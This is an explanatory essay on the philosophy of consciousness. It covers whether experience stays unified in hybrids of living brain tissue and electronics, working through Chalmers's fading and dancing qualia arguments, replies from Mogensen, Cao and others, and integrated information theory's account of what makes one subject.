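# Unified experience in systems that join living brain tissue and artificial hardware

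## What makes experience unified, and what counts as a hybrid system?

A hybrid system joins living neural tissue to artificial hardware so closely that each affects the other's ongoing processing. The tissue may be a whole human brain or a few cells in a dish. The hardware may be a light-sensitive chip, a stimulator that responds to brain activity or, so far only in thought experiments, an artificial counterpart of half a brain. A person normally takes everything they see, hear, feel and think at a given moment to be part of one experience. Philosophers have long disagreed about what this unity consists in, and the disagreement matters more when the system underlying the experience is partly electronic.

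Surgeons have fitted a small number of patients with a chip under the retina that turns light into electrical pulses. Surviving nerve cells carry the signal to the brain. A woman who has lost the centre of her retina to disease could use such a chip to make out the rough shape of a chair in the centre of her visual field, while seeing the walls and door of the room in the ordinary way with the living retina that remains. She would probably say that she sees one room, but whether she is right could depend on what "one" means.

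### Kinds of unity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025) lists ten concepts of unity and adds that there are others. Some concern what the experiences are about. If the woman sees the chair as being to the left of the door, her two kinds of vision have spatial unity, meaning that they present their objects as lying in one space. That helps her cross the room, but it can't be what unifies a whole consciousness. *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003) points out that a mood such as melancholy doesn't present anything as having a location, yet seems to belong with the person's other experiences.

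Subject unity is simpler. Two experiences have it when the same subject has both at the same time. A subject is whatever has the experiences, and there is something it is like for the subject to have them. Bayne and Chalmers set this notion aside as trivial because all of a subject's experiences are that subject's by definition. In a hybrid system, it is trivial only once someone has established how many subjects the system contains.

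Two experiences have access unity if their contents are available together for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. Suppose a person has one experience of a door and another of a chair. If the experiences have access unity, she can use their contents together, for instance by saying that the chair blocks the way to the door, even if she never does.

When a person sees a door and a chair, there is something it is like to see each one. The two experiences are phenomenally unified if there is also something it is like to have both at once, in a joint experience that includes them. Bayne and Chalmers defend, without claiming to prove, the thesis that all the experiences a subject has at a time are necessarily phenomenally unified. Duindam (2020), in *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis*, objects that the thesis is too vague until someone defines "subject", and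 that every plausible definition makes it trivially true.

Putting experiences side by side is not enough to produce a joint one. William James made the point in 1890 with twelve men who each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, asks what distinguishes communication and coordination between separate centres of consciousness from activity within a single one. The same question applies to hybrids. A chip and a brain that exchange signals might be two separate centres or parts of one, or the chip might have no experience at all.

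### Measuring one kind and inferring the other

Experimenters can test for access unity fairly directly. They could flash one shape onto the woman's living retina and another onto the chip, then ask her whether the shapes match. If she can name each shape but can't compare them, her access unity is impaired, but that doesn't show that she has two separate experiences.

George Sperling's 1960 experiment is the standard illustration. Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds. After the letters vanished, a tone indicated which row to report, and people got an average of 3.3 of its four letters right, whichever row it was. When he asked for all twelve letters, they managed 4.5. On the natural reading, any one row was available to them, but not all three together, because the process of reporting can handle only a few letters at a time. Bayne and Chalmers argue that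 the viewers' experience was nonetheless unified, because there was presumably something it was like to see the whole display, whether they experienced sharp letters or hazy patches.

So access unity can fail while phenomenal unity survives. And success on a comparison task doesn't prove phenomenal unity, since two people who each see a shape can work out over the telephone whether the shapes match. Marcel (1994), replying to Hurley about failed comparisons in split-brain patients (people who have had the main connection between their brain hemispheres surgically cut), suggested that these failures may have little to do with consciousness at all.

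Access is still relevant to phenomenal unity. Bayne once held that split-brain patients might lack access unity while keeping phenomenal unity, but he later gave up the view. One reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that failures of access remain the strongest behavioural evidence for failures of phenomenal unity. Researchers who discount them have little other evidence to use.

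Inferring from behaviour whether experience is unified requires a principle linking the two. Bayne (2010), in *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, a chapter of his book, says that any such principle will be open to dispute. An argument for disunity must establish first that the creature has both experiences, and then that it does not have them together. Even the first is hard to establish. Bayne recounts unpublished experiments by Cummings in which people saw rows of five letters in rapid succession and pressed one key if a target letter was present and another if it was not. When urged to hurry, they tended to press the correct key for letters that the following display had blanked out, then apologise a moment later for what they thought was a mistake. The key press suggests that they saw the letter, but the apology suggests that they didn't. Bayne gives introspective reports some priority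 over other behaviour but also counts intentional action as evidence. An implant patient who reached accurately for a chair while denying that she saw one would present the same difficulty.

### Partial unity

We have assumed so far that two experiences belong either to one overall experience or to two. There may be a third possibility, called partial unity. For example, the woman might experience the sight of the door together with the sound of a friend's voice, and the voice together with the sight of the chair through the chip, but not experience the door together with the chair.

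Most people's first reaction is that it can't happen. In Hurley's example, someone perceives that the grass is wet together with perceiving that the sky is blue, and has that same perception of the sky together with a perception that the wind is strong. It seems to follow that she perceives the wet grass and the strong wind together. The assumption behind this is that co-consciousness, the relation between experiences had together, is transitive:

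(A with B) and (B with C) → (A with C)

"Is the same height as" is transitive. "Is a neighbour of" isn't. The dispute over partial unity is about which of these co-consciousness resembles.

Bayne and Chalmers think it resembles the first. A partially unified subject would have no total experience, so there would be no single answer to what it was like to be her at that moment, and they suspect that this is impossible and perhaps incoherent. Hurley replies, in later work that they quote, that nobody should expect to imagine what partial unity is like, because there couldn't be anything it is like. Elizabeth Schechter, a philosopher who has written at length on split brains, adds that nobody can imagine having two separate streams of consciousness from a single viewpoint either, yet it would be odd to reject that possibility without looking at any evidence. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue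 similarly, in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, that humans' inability to imagine a bat's experience of echolocation is no reason to think bats don't have it. These replies seem to remove an argument against partial unity, but they don't give a reason to believe in it.

A more awkward problem is telling partial unity apart from duplication. In the example, the voice is experienced once and that experience is shared. But there may instead be two token experiences of the voice (a token is one particular occurrence, as opposed to a kind), one experienced together with the door and the other with the chair. Transitivity would then hold, and there would be two complete streams with partly matching contents. Hurley argues that introspection could not decide between the two descriptions, because the duplicates would not be experienced together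 and so nobody could notice that there were two. If one description is correct, something outside the contents of consciousness must make it so.

The number of experiences in a hybrid system depends on how one counts them. Bayne (2010), in the chapter *Phenomenal Unity*, identifies a token experience by its subject, its time and what it is like. On that rule, one subject can't have two exactly similar experiences at once. Someone who counts by physical basis instead could allow it. Suppose that living tissue in a hybrid processes a friend's voice, an artificial centre processes it again, and both processes are conscious. Counting by physical basis gives two experiences of the voice. Bayne's rule gives one if there is one subject and two if there are two, so it can't be used to work out the number of subjects from the number of experiences.

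### How unified is ordinary experience?

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience*, doubts that ordinary human experience is unified. He gives the example of driving absent-mindedly along a familiar road while thinking about philosophy. The driver sees the road, feels the wheel and has the thoughts, but these three influence one another only weakly, so Schwitzgebel questions whether the driver experiences them together. Most discussions of hybrids take the ordinary human mind as their model of a unified mind and ask whether hardware would disrupt that unity.

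The obvious reason to think experience is always unified is that it seems unified whenever one checks. Schwitzgebel compares this to a four-year-old who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on every time she opens the door. Checking whether experiences are unified may be what unifies them. Memory doesn't avoid the problem, because remembering three experiences together is different from remembering that they were unified. He suggests using a random beeper to catch oneself unprepared, and reports that he found the judgement difficult when he tried it. He also takes the fact that cognitive processes run largely independently of one another as evidence against constant unity, and he leans towards the view that unity comes in degrees. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* (Schwitzgebel 2026) repeats the doubt about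 humans more tentatively, as a possibility that thinking about artificial systems should bring to mind.

In *Motivating the Unity Thesis* (2010), Bayne had already considered the refrigerator-light problem, the possibility that introspection produces the unity it seems to find. He says the analogy worries people because they already know that opening a refrigerator door can switch on a light, but they have no comparable reason to think that introspection produces unity. He finds it more plausible that introspection was added late to older mechanisms that keep a creature aware of its body and surroundings, and that these older mechanisms unify experience. He also thinks that people are aware of their own experience in the background for much of waking life, so introspection is less rare than the objection implies.

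Bayne calls the idea that unity needs little working memory or first-person thought a hunch, and he allows that unity might depend on capacities for integration that tend to accompany introspection. If so, unity could fail in the very states where people are least able to check for it, such as delirium. Schwitzgebel says his own suggestion was a week old when he published it. Neither has evidence that would decide the matter, but Bayne's reply gives some reason to keep treating unity as the default for an ordinary awake adult.

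Bayne generalises from the unity of his own experience to that of other people's because deep and stable features of human cognitive architecture probably fix the structure of consciousness. A retinal chip leaves nearly all of that architecture intact, so his argument applies to the woman in the example about as well as to anyone. A device that took over a large part of the cortex would change that architecture, so the argument would give much less reason to think that the resulting hybrid had unified experience.

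### Kinds of hybrid

It therefore matters what the artificial part does. The table sorts hybrids by that role.

| Role of the artificial part | Example | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a sense | A cochlear implant that stimulates the auditory nerve; a retinal chip | Cochlear implants are routine; few people have retinal chips |
| Modulates activity in a closed loop | A stimulator that detects the start of an epileptic seizure and responds with pulses | In clinical use |
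| Replaces a region | A device that does the work of a damaged part of the brain | Experimental devices imitate some of the signalling in the hippocampus, a region needed for memory; replacement of a whole region is hypothetical |
| Acts as a second processing centre | An artificial hemisphere that perceives and decides alongside a living one | Hypothetical |

Sensory implants are hybrids only in a loose sense. The chip affects the brain, but the brain affects the chip mainly by moving the eyes or head, which changes the light that reaches it. A closed-loop implant fits the definition better, because it records neural activity and stimulates the tissue in response, and the tissue's reaction alters what the device records next. Laboratories have also wired electronic neurons into small living circuits, where the artificial cell exchanges signals with its neighbours. The coupling is very close,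 but there is little reason to suppose that a circuit of a few cells is a subject of experience.

No one has shown that the artificial part contributes experience of its own in any existing case, and no existing case requires it to. When a retinal chip supplies a signal, the living visual system can process it as it did signals from the eye, so the chip may be compared to a pair of glasses placed further in. This comparison is weaker for an artificial replacement for a brain region, which does processing that may be part of the experience itself, and it fails altogether for a second processing centre. Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that in artificial systems, complete disconnection between subsystems might yield separate centres of experience, while partial connection might yield experience that is only partly unified. If that is right, an artificial hemisphere with a limited connection to a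 living one would be a natural place to look for partial unity.

Whether an artificial hemisphere could have experiences to unify depends on whether experience requires a particular substrate, the physical material in which a process runs. Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what the parts of a system do, not on what they are made of. If an electronic part did everything relevant that the tissue it replaced did, with the same effects on the rest of the brain, they would expect the experience to stay the same. They can disagree about how much fine detail "everything relevant" has to include.

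Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on properties of living systems, so an electronic part could match a neuron's signals and still lack whatever makes the neuron's activity conscious. John Searle, who named the view, allowed that something other than neurons might produce consciousness, but only if it had the same causal powers as the brain, and he denied that running the right program was enough. A biological naturalist who doubts that present electronics have those powers would say that the woman with the retinal chip has a single experience, produced by her living brain from an unusual input, but that a person with an artificial hemisphere might have only half the experience she appears to have.

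## Would experience stay whole if some neurons were replaced by electronics?

A biological naturalist expects an electronic part to leave a gap in a person's experience even if it does all the work of the tissue it replaced. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks it would leave no gap, and his arguments turn on what life would be like for someone whose brain was only partly electronic. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a principle of organisational invariance: if a system is conscious, then any other system with the same functional organisation will have experiences of exactly the same kind. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.)

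A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on earlier states and inputs, regardless of what the components are made of. It must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, which for a brain probably means describing single neurons. Chalmers accepts that a silicon copy with no experience is logically possible, but argues that the laws of nature very probably rule it out. He offers plausibility arguments rather than a proof.

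### Fading qualia

In six steps, Chalmers derives an awkward result from the assumption that a silicon duplicate of a person, with the same functional organisation, has no experience at all.

1. Surgeons could replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that does the same local job. Converters would turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back again.
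2. They could go on to the neighbouring neurons, removing the converters between one chip and the next, until no neurons remained. The organisation would stay the same throughout, and so would the behaviour.
3. The person had vivid experience at the start, and the duplicate at the end has none. So experience either stops suddenly at some stage or fades over many.
4. A sudden stop is implausible. One neuron, or a few molecules inside it, would make the difference between rich experience and none, and no known law of nature has a jump like that.
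5. Fading is implausible too, because somebody partway through would be conscious and rational, yet wrong about nearly all of their own experience.
6. So the supposition is probably false, and the silicon duplicate has experience.

Chalmers denies that the argument works like the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap, though the two look similar. He accepts that there might be degrees of experience between full and absent, but he objects to what the intermediate degrees would be like for the person who had them.

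David Chalmers imagines a man named Joe whose neurons are gradually being replaced by silicon chips. With about half of his brain replaced, Joe is at a basketball game. He exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only pale pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise but experiences only a distant rumble. Joe isn't lying. If belief depends on how the brain functions, he believes what he says, and paying closer attention won't correct his mistake. Experience also fades when someone falls asleep, but then the person's functioning fades too, including the ability to tell similar shades of red apart.

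Joe is a hybrid, and Chalmers imagines his losses as spread evenly over everything he sees and hears, but they could instead be confined to one area. The chips replace groups of neighbouring neurons, so the surgeons might have replaced his whole right hemisphere, which handles the left half of the visual field, and left the other hemisphere alone. If electronics can't support experience, this Joe sees only the right half of the court. He still describes both halves correctly and is sure that he sees both. He is right about only half of his visual experience, and he can't find out that he is systematically wrong about the rest. The naturalist who expected half an experience behind normal behaviour is committed to something like this.

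John Searle had already described a different outcome in 1992. In the passage that Chalmers quotes, a patient's experience shrinks as silicon replaces more of his brain. When the doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice, which he no longer controls, say that he sees a red object. The patient understands correctly what is happening to his experience but can't report it.

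Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to this knowledge, or to his amazement and his wish to cry out. The surviving neurons are doing just what they did before, when they helped to support the thought that this was a nice basketball game, and the chips are doing what the old neurons did. Searle could keep the story only by claiming that beliefs don't depend on anything that happens in the brain, which would be an odd position for someone who thinks the biology of the brain produces the mind. Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

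Searle also suggested that the patient might slowly become paralysed. Chalmers sets this case aside because his principle applies only if the chips preserve the brain's organisation, and a paralysed patient's chips have failed to do so. Paralysis is still a reasonable prediction of what would happen if surgeons tried the replacement.

### Could the halfway brain be wrong about itself?

Some people with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers distinguishes them from Joe because their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that if Joe is so wrong about his experience, whatever he uses to introspect is malfunctioning, so in a natural sense he is ill. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because he functions just as he did with a living brain,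 but the dispute is about whether functioning is all that matters. Mogensen still finds Joe's case bizarre and wouldn't be surprised if somebody repaired the argument. The repair would need some reason to trust introspection in a half-electronic brain, and all the evidence that introspection is reliable comes from people with living brains.

Mogensen's own reply is that Joe's experience neither fades nor stops at a definite point. He supposes that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that only activity in a brain counts, much as only H2O counts as water. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, because "brain" has no sharp boundary. Partway through, it is therefore indeterminate whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other experience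 in its place, such as seeing pale pink.

Mogensen numbers the stages X₁ to Xₙ and calls the original experience E. X₁ has E and Xₙ doesn't. But there is no stage *i* for which it is true that

Xᵢ has E and Xᵢ₊₁ does not have E

because in the middle of the series "Xᵢ has E" is neither true nor false. On some theories of vagueness he can add that it becomes less true with each chip.

If Mogensen is right, a half-electronic brain has either the whole experience or none of it, or there is no fact of the matter. This conclusion depends on the assumption that conscious activity is brain-wide, which Mogensen thinks is reasonable but admits is controversial. Some researchers tie visual experience to activity in the visual areas alone, and on their view a chip there might remove sight without affecting hearing. Accepting Mogensen's view also means accepting that there could be no fact about whether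 a man cheering at a basketball game is conscious. I suspect few people would find that easier to believe than Chalmers's conclusion.

Nick Bostrom has suggested instead that Joe's experience might keep the same quality but there might be less of it, in the sense in which there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen points out in a note that the argument still applies. If the quality stays the same to the end, the all-silicon duplicate is conscious after all. If it stays the same until the last step and then vanishes, experience has stopped suddenly.

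### Dancing qualia

Even if the silicon duplicate is conscious, it might see blue where the person saw red. The fading argument can't rule this out. Someone partway through the replacement would see a color in between and wouldn't be badly wrong about anything, because their experience would still contain every distinction they claimed to see. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument.

If surgeons replaced a brain with silicon a tenth at a time, and this eventually changed the person's experience of red to blue, at least one step would have to make a difference large enough to notice, because ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue. Two brains could therefore differ in no more than a tenth of their material and still have noticeably different colour experiences. Surgeons could then install a silicon version of that tenth in the person's head as a backup,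 with a switch. Both circuits would receive the same inputs, so the idle one would keep up to date, but only one at a time would affect the rest of the brain.

The person looks at an apple and sees red. When someone flips the switch, the person sees blue instead. Their brain carries on exactly as it would have without the flip, so they don't react, and no new thought occurs to them. If someone kept flipping the switch, the colours would "dance" before the person's eyes, but the person would notice nothing even while paying full attention. Chalmers concludes that the colours wouldn't change at all. In 1995 he thought this argument was even stronger than the one from fading, but Mogensen notes that he now thinks the fading argument is stronger.

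van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, object that a change of experience is not the same as an experience of change. They call the person with the living circuit connected CarboBob and the person with the silicon circuit connected SiliBob. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue. The argument needs somebody to whom the apple seems to change colour, and they say that there is nobody.

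Their main reason concerns memory. To notice a change, SiliBob would have to remember how the apple looked a moment ago. They think people remember a visual experience by reactivating some of the machinery that produced it, and in SiliBob that machinery is now silicon. So he remembers the apple as blue, sees it as blue, and correctly reports no difference. They reach the same conclusion by imagining that the switch replaces the entire brain. The new brain would be just as it is even if the old one had never existed, so it can't contain a sense of having changed.

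Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that Chalmers has assumed there is only one person, although the switch could naturally be described as alternating between two. They advise against arguing for either reading. Individuals can reasonably be counted by their physical material or by their organisation, they say, so any argument that relies on the number will beg the question.

I think the objection succeeds against the argument as Chalmers states it, but some strangeness remains. If SiliBob is the same person as CarboBob, his memory of seeing blue a second ago is false, so he is wrong about his recent experience rather than his present one. Someone who wants to avoid that must say that SiliBob wasn't there a second ago, and so that swapping a tenth of a brain can replace one subject with another.

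Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find it at all absurd that introspection should miss a real difference in experience when the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same. Chalmers would answer that the molecules in everyone's neurons change all the time while the neurons keep doing the same job. If differences that don't affect function could alter experience, everyone's experience of colour might already be switching back and forth unnoticed.

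The switch can control only a limited share of the brain. Chalmers says that if it swapped half the brain, one might reasonably think it created a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. He might allow it to swap as much as 20 or 25 per cent. He doesn't need more, since colour experience may depend on a small part of the visual cortex. This seriously limits the dancing argument for hybrids, because it can't be applied in a single step to a person with an artificial hemisphere.

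### What neurons do besides firing

All this assumes that a chip could do a neuron's job. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that neurons do much more than philosophers have supposed. Besides adding up their inputs and either firing or not, they respond to nitric oxide, which spreads through tissue without needing a synapse. Single branches of a neuron can produce local spikes and release transmitter without much effect on the rest of the cell. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. ATP carries energy within cells and also acts as a signal between them, so one can't neatly separate the brain's information processing from its metabolism.

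This causes a problem where the living and electronic parts meet. In Chalmers's scheme, the surgeons keep the converters at the border of the silicon region and discard those inside it. If a neuron well inside that region had been releasing nitric oxide, some of it may have reached living cells beyond the border. A chip that copied only the neuron's spikes would cut off that supply. A neuron's activity also changes how it will respond next time, and a replacement would have to change in the same way. Cao doubts that anything much unlike a neuron could do all of this at the right speed. Mogensen cites Cao's work and Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2016 work for the possibility that only neurons, glia and similar cells could have a conscious brain's full organisation.

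Chalmers can reply that if other cells matter, they are part of the organisation, and the surgeons must replace them too. If silicon can't do what the cells do, then no silicon duplicate exists and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle, which claims only that the same organisation would bring the same mental state. This protects the principle but might leave it with no hybrids to apply to. She is more hopeful about narrow abilities in restricted conditions, where fewer of a neuron's properties matter. An implant would probably restore abilities of this kind.

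People who think biology matters also disagree about why. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, points out that for Cao, biology matters because nothing else can do what it does, while Block thinks it adds something necessary for consciousness that isn't a function. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, also ties consciousness to our nature as living organisms. Chalmers's arguments are aimed at views like Block's. If Cao is right, nobody can build Joe, so his case is not an objection to her view.

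### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue for a position between functionalism and biological naturalism, which they call biological computationalism. They think the brain computes, but not in the way a digital computer does. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they say this computation mixes discrete events with continuous processes, has no clean division between levels, and is shaped throughout by the need to save energy. They claim that changing the implementation in a brain changes the computation, whereas a laptop's program can be described without mentioning transistors.

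A talk by Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, gives examples. Some neurons never fire but pass on a smoothly varying voltage, which can carry more information per second than a train of spikes. Neurons also influence one another through the electric fields their combined activity produces, which make nearby cells more or less likely to fire. Milinkovic, who gave the talk, presents measurements of how tightly the brain's large-scale activity depends on its small-scale activity. The link was tighter in people who were awake than in people in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol or xenon. But it was also looser in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, so its tightness is an imperfect indicator of consciousness. We can't learn from measurements of living brains whether electronics could have the same link. Milinkovic describes the three properties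 as at best necessary for consciousness.

The theory could mean two things for a hybrid. The first is that a chip which reproduced a neuron's spikes but not its electric field would change how the living cells around it behaved, so it wouldn't be a true replacement, which is Cao's point again. The second is that a digital chip would be the wrong sort of thing even if it made no difference to those cells, because it would calculate step by step a continuous process that a neuron simply undergoes. Some of what the two researchers say suggests this stronger view, for instance that digital systems can only approximate the continuity that brains actually have. But the stronger view leads back to the case of Joe, who would have digital chips with perfect outputs, a changed or missing experience, and no idea that anything was wrong.

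They don't think that only carbon-based life can be conscious. Milinkovic leaves open whether neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the structure and operation of neurons, might have the right properties.

### The neuromorphic twin

In *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024) respond to the objection that nobody could replace even a single neuron. They imagine a neuromorphic chip that grows up with its host, rather than a neuron-by-neuron copy of an adult's brain. In their scenario, a baby is born with a disease that damages the cortex and impairs movement and speech. Doctors implant a soft, flexible chip with connections that change through learning. The chip receives signals from the child's limbs and speech muscles, along with sight and sound from glasses and earpieces, and it stimulates the child's muscles.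 The child's blood sugar controls the chip's energy supply. Over the years, the chip learns to work out what the child is trying to do and say, and to help. It may also learn to represent the child's feelings.

Engineers then copy what the chips in many such children have learned and assemble a complete artificial brain in an artificial body. If every piece of that brain can help produce some patient's conscious experience, Benitez and colleagues see no reason why the whole brain shouldn't be conscious.

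This weakens the objection from fine detail. A developing brain adapts to what it is given, so the chip needn't match any particular neuron. The chip could also meet some of Milinkovic and Aru's conditions, since it is partly analogue and its energy supply depends on the body. But this case lacks the exact duplication that Chalmers's argument needs. There was never an all-living version of this child with the same organisation, so one can't say that the child must have the same experience as that version.

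The conclusion also depends on the claim that each piece helps to produce experience. If a child speaks and moves normally with the chip's help, the chip is doing useful work. But a retinal chip also does useful work, and the living brain may still produce all of the experience. Even if each piece had contributed experience in its own patient, it did so alongside a large amount of living tissue, which the artificial brain would lack. The idea works better as a reply to people who say that close integration of chip and brain is impossible in principle than as evidence that the chip would share in the child's experience.

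### How much has to stay the same?

An implant like this might send the right signals to the surrounding brain while working quite differently inside. Functionalists disagree about whether that would be enough to preserve experience. Pelczar describes an extreme case, known as Blockhead, in which a computer running a gigantic set of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain. Each incoming pattern of sensory signals matches an entry that lists the signals to send to the muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. The body behaves exactly as before. Most functionalists say that this system would have no experience, because its internal processing is wrong. Pelczar argues for the minority view that the relation between inputs and outputs is what counts.

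Suppose the spreadsheets replaced only the visual cortex. The rest of the brain would receive the same signals as before, and the person would say they saw the apple. A functionalist who thinks a table of entries can't see would have to accept that this person was wrong, even though that kind of mistake was supposed to be implausible in Joe's case. Pelczar uses a version of the dancing argument to support his own view, so the argument may establish more than most functionalists would accept.

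Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, challenge functionalism without replacing any neurons. They keep the neurons' activity the same and change only what the neurons would have done in other circumstances. They simulated a visual cortex of five neurons, showed it a green light and recorded every neuron's voltage. Then they connected each neuron to a device that would push its voltage back to the recorded value whenever it strayed. When they showed the green light again, the voltages matched the recording, so the devices did nothing. Yet the network could no longer have responded differently to a red light. If functional organisation includes what the system would do in other circumstances, as it does in Chalmers's definition, the organisation had changed. A functionalist would apparently have to say that experience could change too, even though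 every neuron's activity was the same.

A functionalist might reply that the neurons were still causing one another to fire and that an idle safeguard doesn't change this. That reply seems reasonable, but it makes experience depend on actual causes rather than on the full set of rules in Chalmers's definition. Hybrids could raise this problem in practice, because a stimulator that fires only when it detects a seizure changes what the brain would do during one, even on days when the stimulator never fires.

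### One experience, or the same experiences apart?

Suppose the premises hold and a person with an artificial hemisphere is an exact functional duplicate of their former self. Chalmers's principle then implies that their experience is unchanged. If they used to see the court and hear the crowd together, there is still something it is like to have both at once, so replacing the hemisphere has not divided their experience.

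But his arguments for the principle give less support to the claim that experience stays whole than to the claim that the experiences are still there. They rely on how badly wrong the person would otherwise be. If the living hemisphere had a vivid experience of the court and the electronic one a vivid experience of the noise, but nobody had the two together, the person's reports of bright uniforms and a loud crowd would each match an experience. The only mistake would be to think that the two experiences belong together. Chalmers concedes that the fading argument can't rule out swapped colours, because someone who has them isn't systematically mistaken. The argument has a similar weakness here, though not quite as bad, since this person does get something wrong.

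A switch doesn't obviously help. Flipping it would have to separate the two experiences without the person noticing, which is absurd only if people can normally tell when their experience is no longer unified. Bayne and Schwitzgebel disagree about how well introspection detects unity even in ordinary brains. Hurley argued that introspection couldn't distinguish one shared experience from two matching ones.

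The principle is also about kinds of experience, not how many there are. Identical twins in identical states would have the same kind of experience but still be two people. Someone might accept everything Chalmers says and still think a half-electronic brain contained two subjects, provided they thought the same of the living brain it copied. Ruling this out requires a separate account of what makes a brain's activity belong to one subject. Integrated information theory, for instance, bases its account on the physical causal structure of the hardware itself, so it can treat a replaced region differently from the tissue it imitates.

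Most hybrids that anyone is likely to build won't be duplicates. An artificial hemisphere that processed images in its own way and was linked to the living one by a few thousand electrodes would differ from a natural hemisphere in organisation as well as material. Chalmers's arguments give a reason to think that the silicon alone wouldn't break up the person's experience, but no reason to think the same of the narrow link.

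## Where do theories of consciousness draw the boundary of one subject?

Most theories of consciousness imply where one subject ends and another begins, though few were designed with hybrids in mind. A single hypothetical case makes them easier to compare. Surgeons replace the region of a woman's cortex that handles colour with a conventional digital chip, which runs a program step by step, timed by a clock. The chip responds to any input with the same signals that the living tissue would have sent. The woman looks at a ripe tomato and calls it red. The chip could be part of the subject who has her experience, lie outside that subject while influencing it, or be a second subject with a small experience of its own.

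### The exclusion postulate

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives the most exact answer. He and his colleagues start from properties that they think every experience must have, and infer from these what the physical basis of experience must be like. One property is that experience is unitary. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) give the example of seeing "HONEYMOON" in the middle of a page, which isn't the same as seeing "HONEY" on the left plus "MOON" on the right. Another property is that experience is definite. Someone lying in bed who sees the room in front of her doesn't also have a smaller experience that leaves out the left half of the room, or a larger one that takes in the wall behind her head.

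The exclusion postulate is the physical counterpart of definiteness. Among sets of elements that overlap, only the one with the most integration is conscious, and the others have no experience at all. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out a procedure for finding that set, which goes roughly like this:

1. Take any set of elements, such as a group of neurons, as a candidate. Hold everything outside it fixed in its current state, so that the surroundings count only as background.
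2. Work out how strongly the candidate's present state constrains its own previous and next states.
3. Cut the candidate into parts at the place where cutting makes the least difference, and measure how much of that constraint disappears. The loss is the candidate's integrated information, written φs. If some cut makes no difference, φs is zero and the candidate is only a collection of separate things.
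4. Do the same for every other candidate that shares elements with it. The one with the highest φs is a "complex", and on this theory a complex is a subject. The rest are not subjects, even if their φs is well above zero.
5. Set the complex aside and look for further complexes among the elements left over.

In one example with three simple units, two of the units together have a φs of 0.17, all three have 0.13, and one alone has 0.06. The pair has the highest φs, so it is the complex, and the third unit lies outside it even though the trio is also integrated. Enlarging a set can lower its φs because its causal power may spread thinly over more possible states, or because the larger set may contain a weak connection that can be cut with little effect. *System Integrated Information* (2022) demonstrates the effect of these "fault lines" in small networks.

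The theory has a second quantity, Φ, which measures how much experience a complex has. Φ adds up the causal structure inside the complex but plays no part in deciding which set is the complex. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) warns against confusing Φ with the first quantity, which identifies the complex. The two are easy to confuse because Tononi and Koch's earlier account used a single Φ for both purposes.

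The values in the next table are invented. Nobody could calculate the real ones, because the number of sets and cuts to check grows exponentially with the size of the system. Albantakis (2025) says in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that a typical worked example has three to six units.

| Candidate | φs with sparse wiring (invented) | φs with denser wiring (invented) |
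|---|---|---|
| Living brain alone | 10 | 10 |
| Chip alone | 1 | 1 |
| Brain and chip together | 8 | 12 |

With sparse wiring, the living brain beats the whole by 10 to 8, so the brain alone is the subject of the woman's experience. The chip affects that experience only from outside. Strictly speaking, the chip shares no elements with the brain, so step 5 might still pick it out as a separate complex with a trace of experience. With denser wiring, the whole beats the brain by 12 to 10. There is then one larger subject that includes the chip, and the living brain is no longer a subject in its own right. (A full calculation would also have to check the brain plus half the chip, half the brain plus the chip, and so on.)

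If engineers added connections one at a time, the number of subjects wouldn't change until the whole passed 10. The brain and the chip would never be partly one subject. The postulate also rules out partial unity, because that would require two complexes to share elements, and complexes can't overlap. Albantakis and colleagues argue that anyone who tries to conceive of an experience that isn't unitary ends up conceiving of two unitary experiences. This argument relies on what people can imagine, so Schechter's objection to such arguments applies here too.

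### Why only the maximum?

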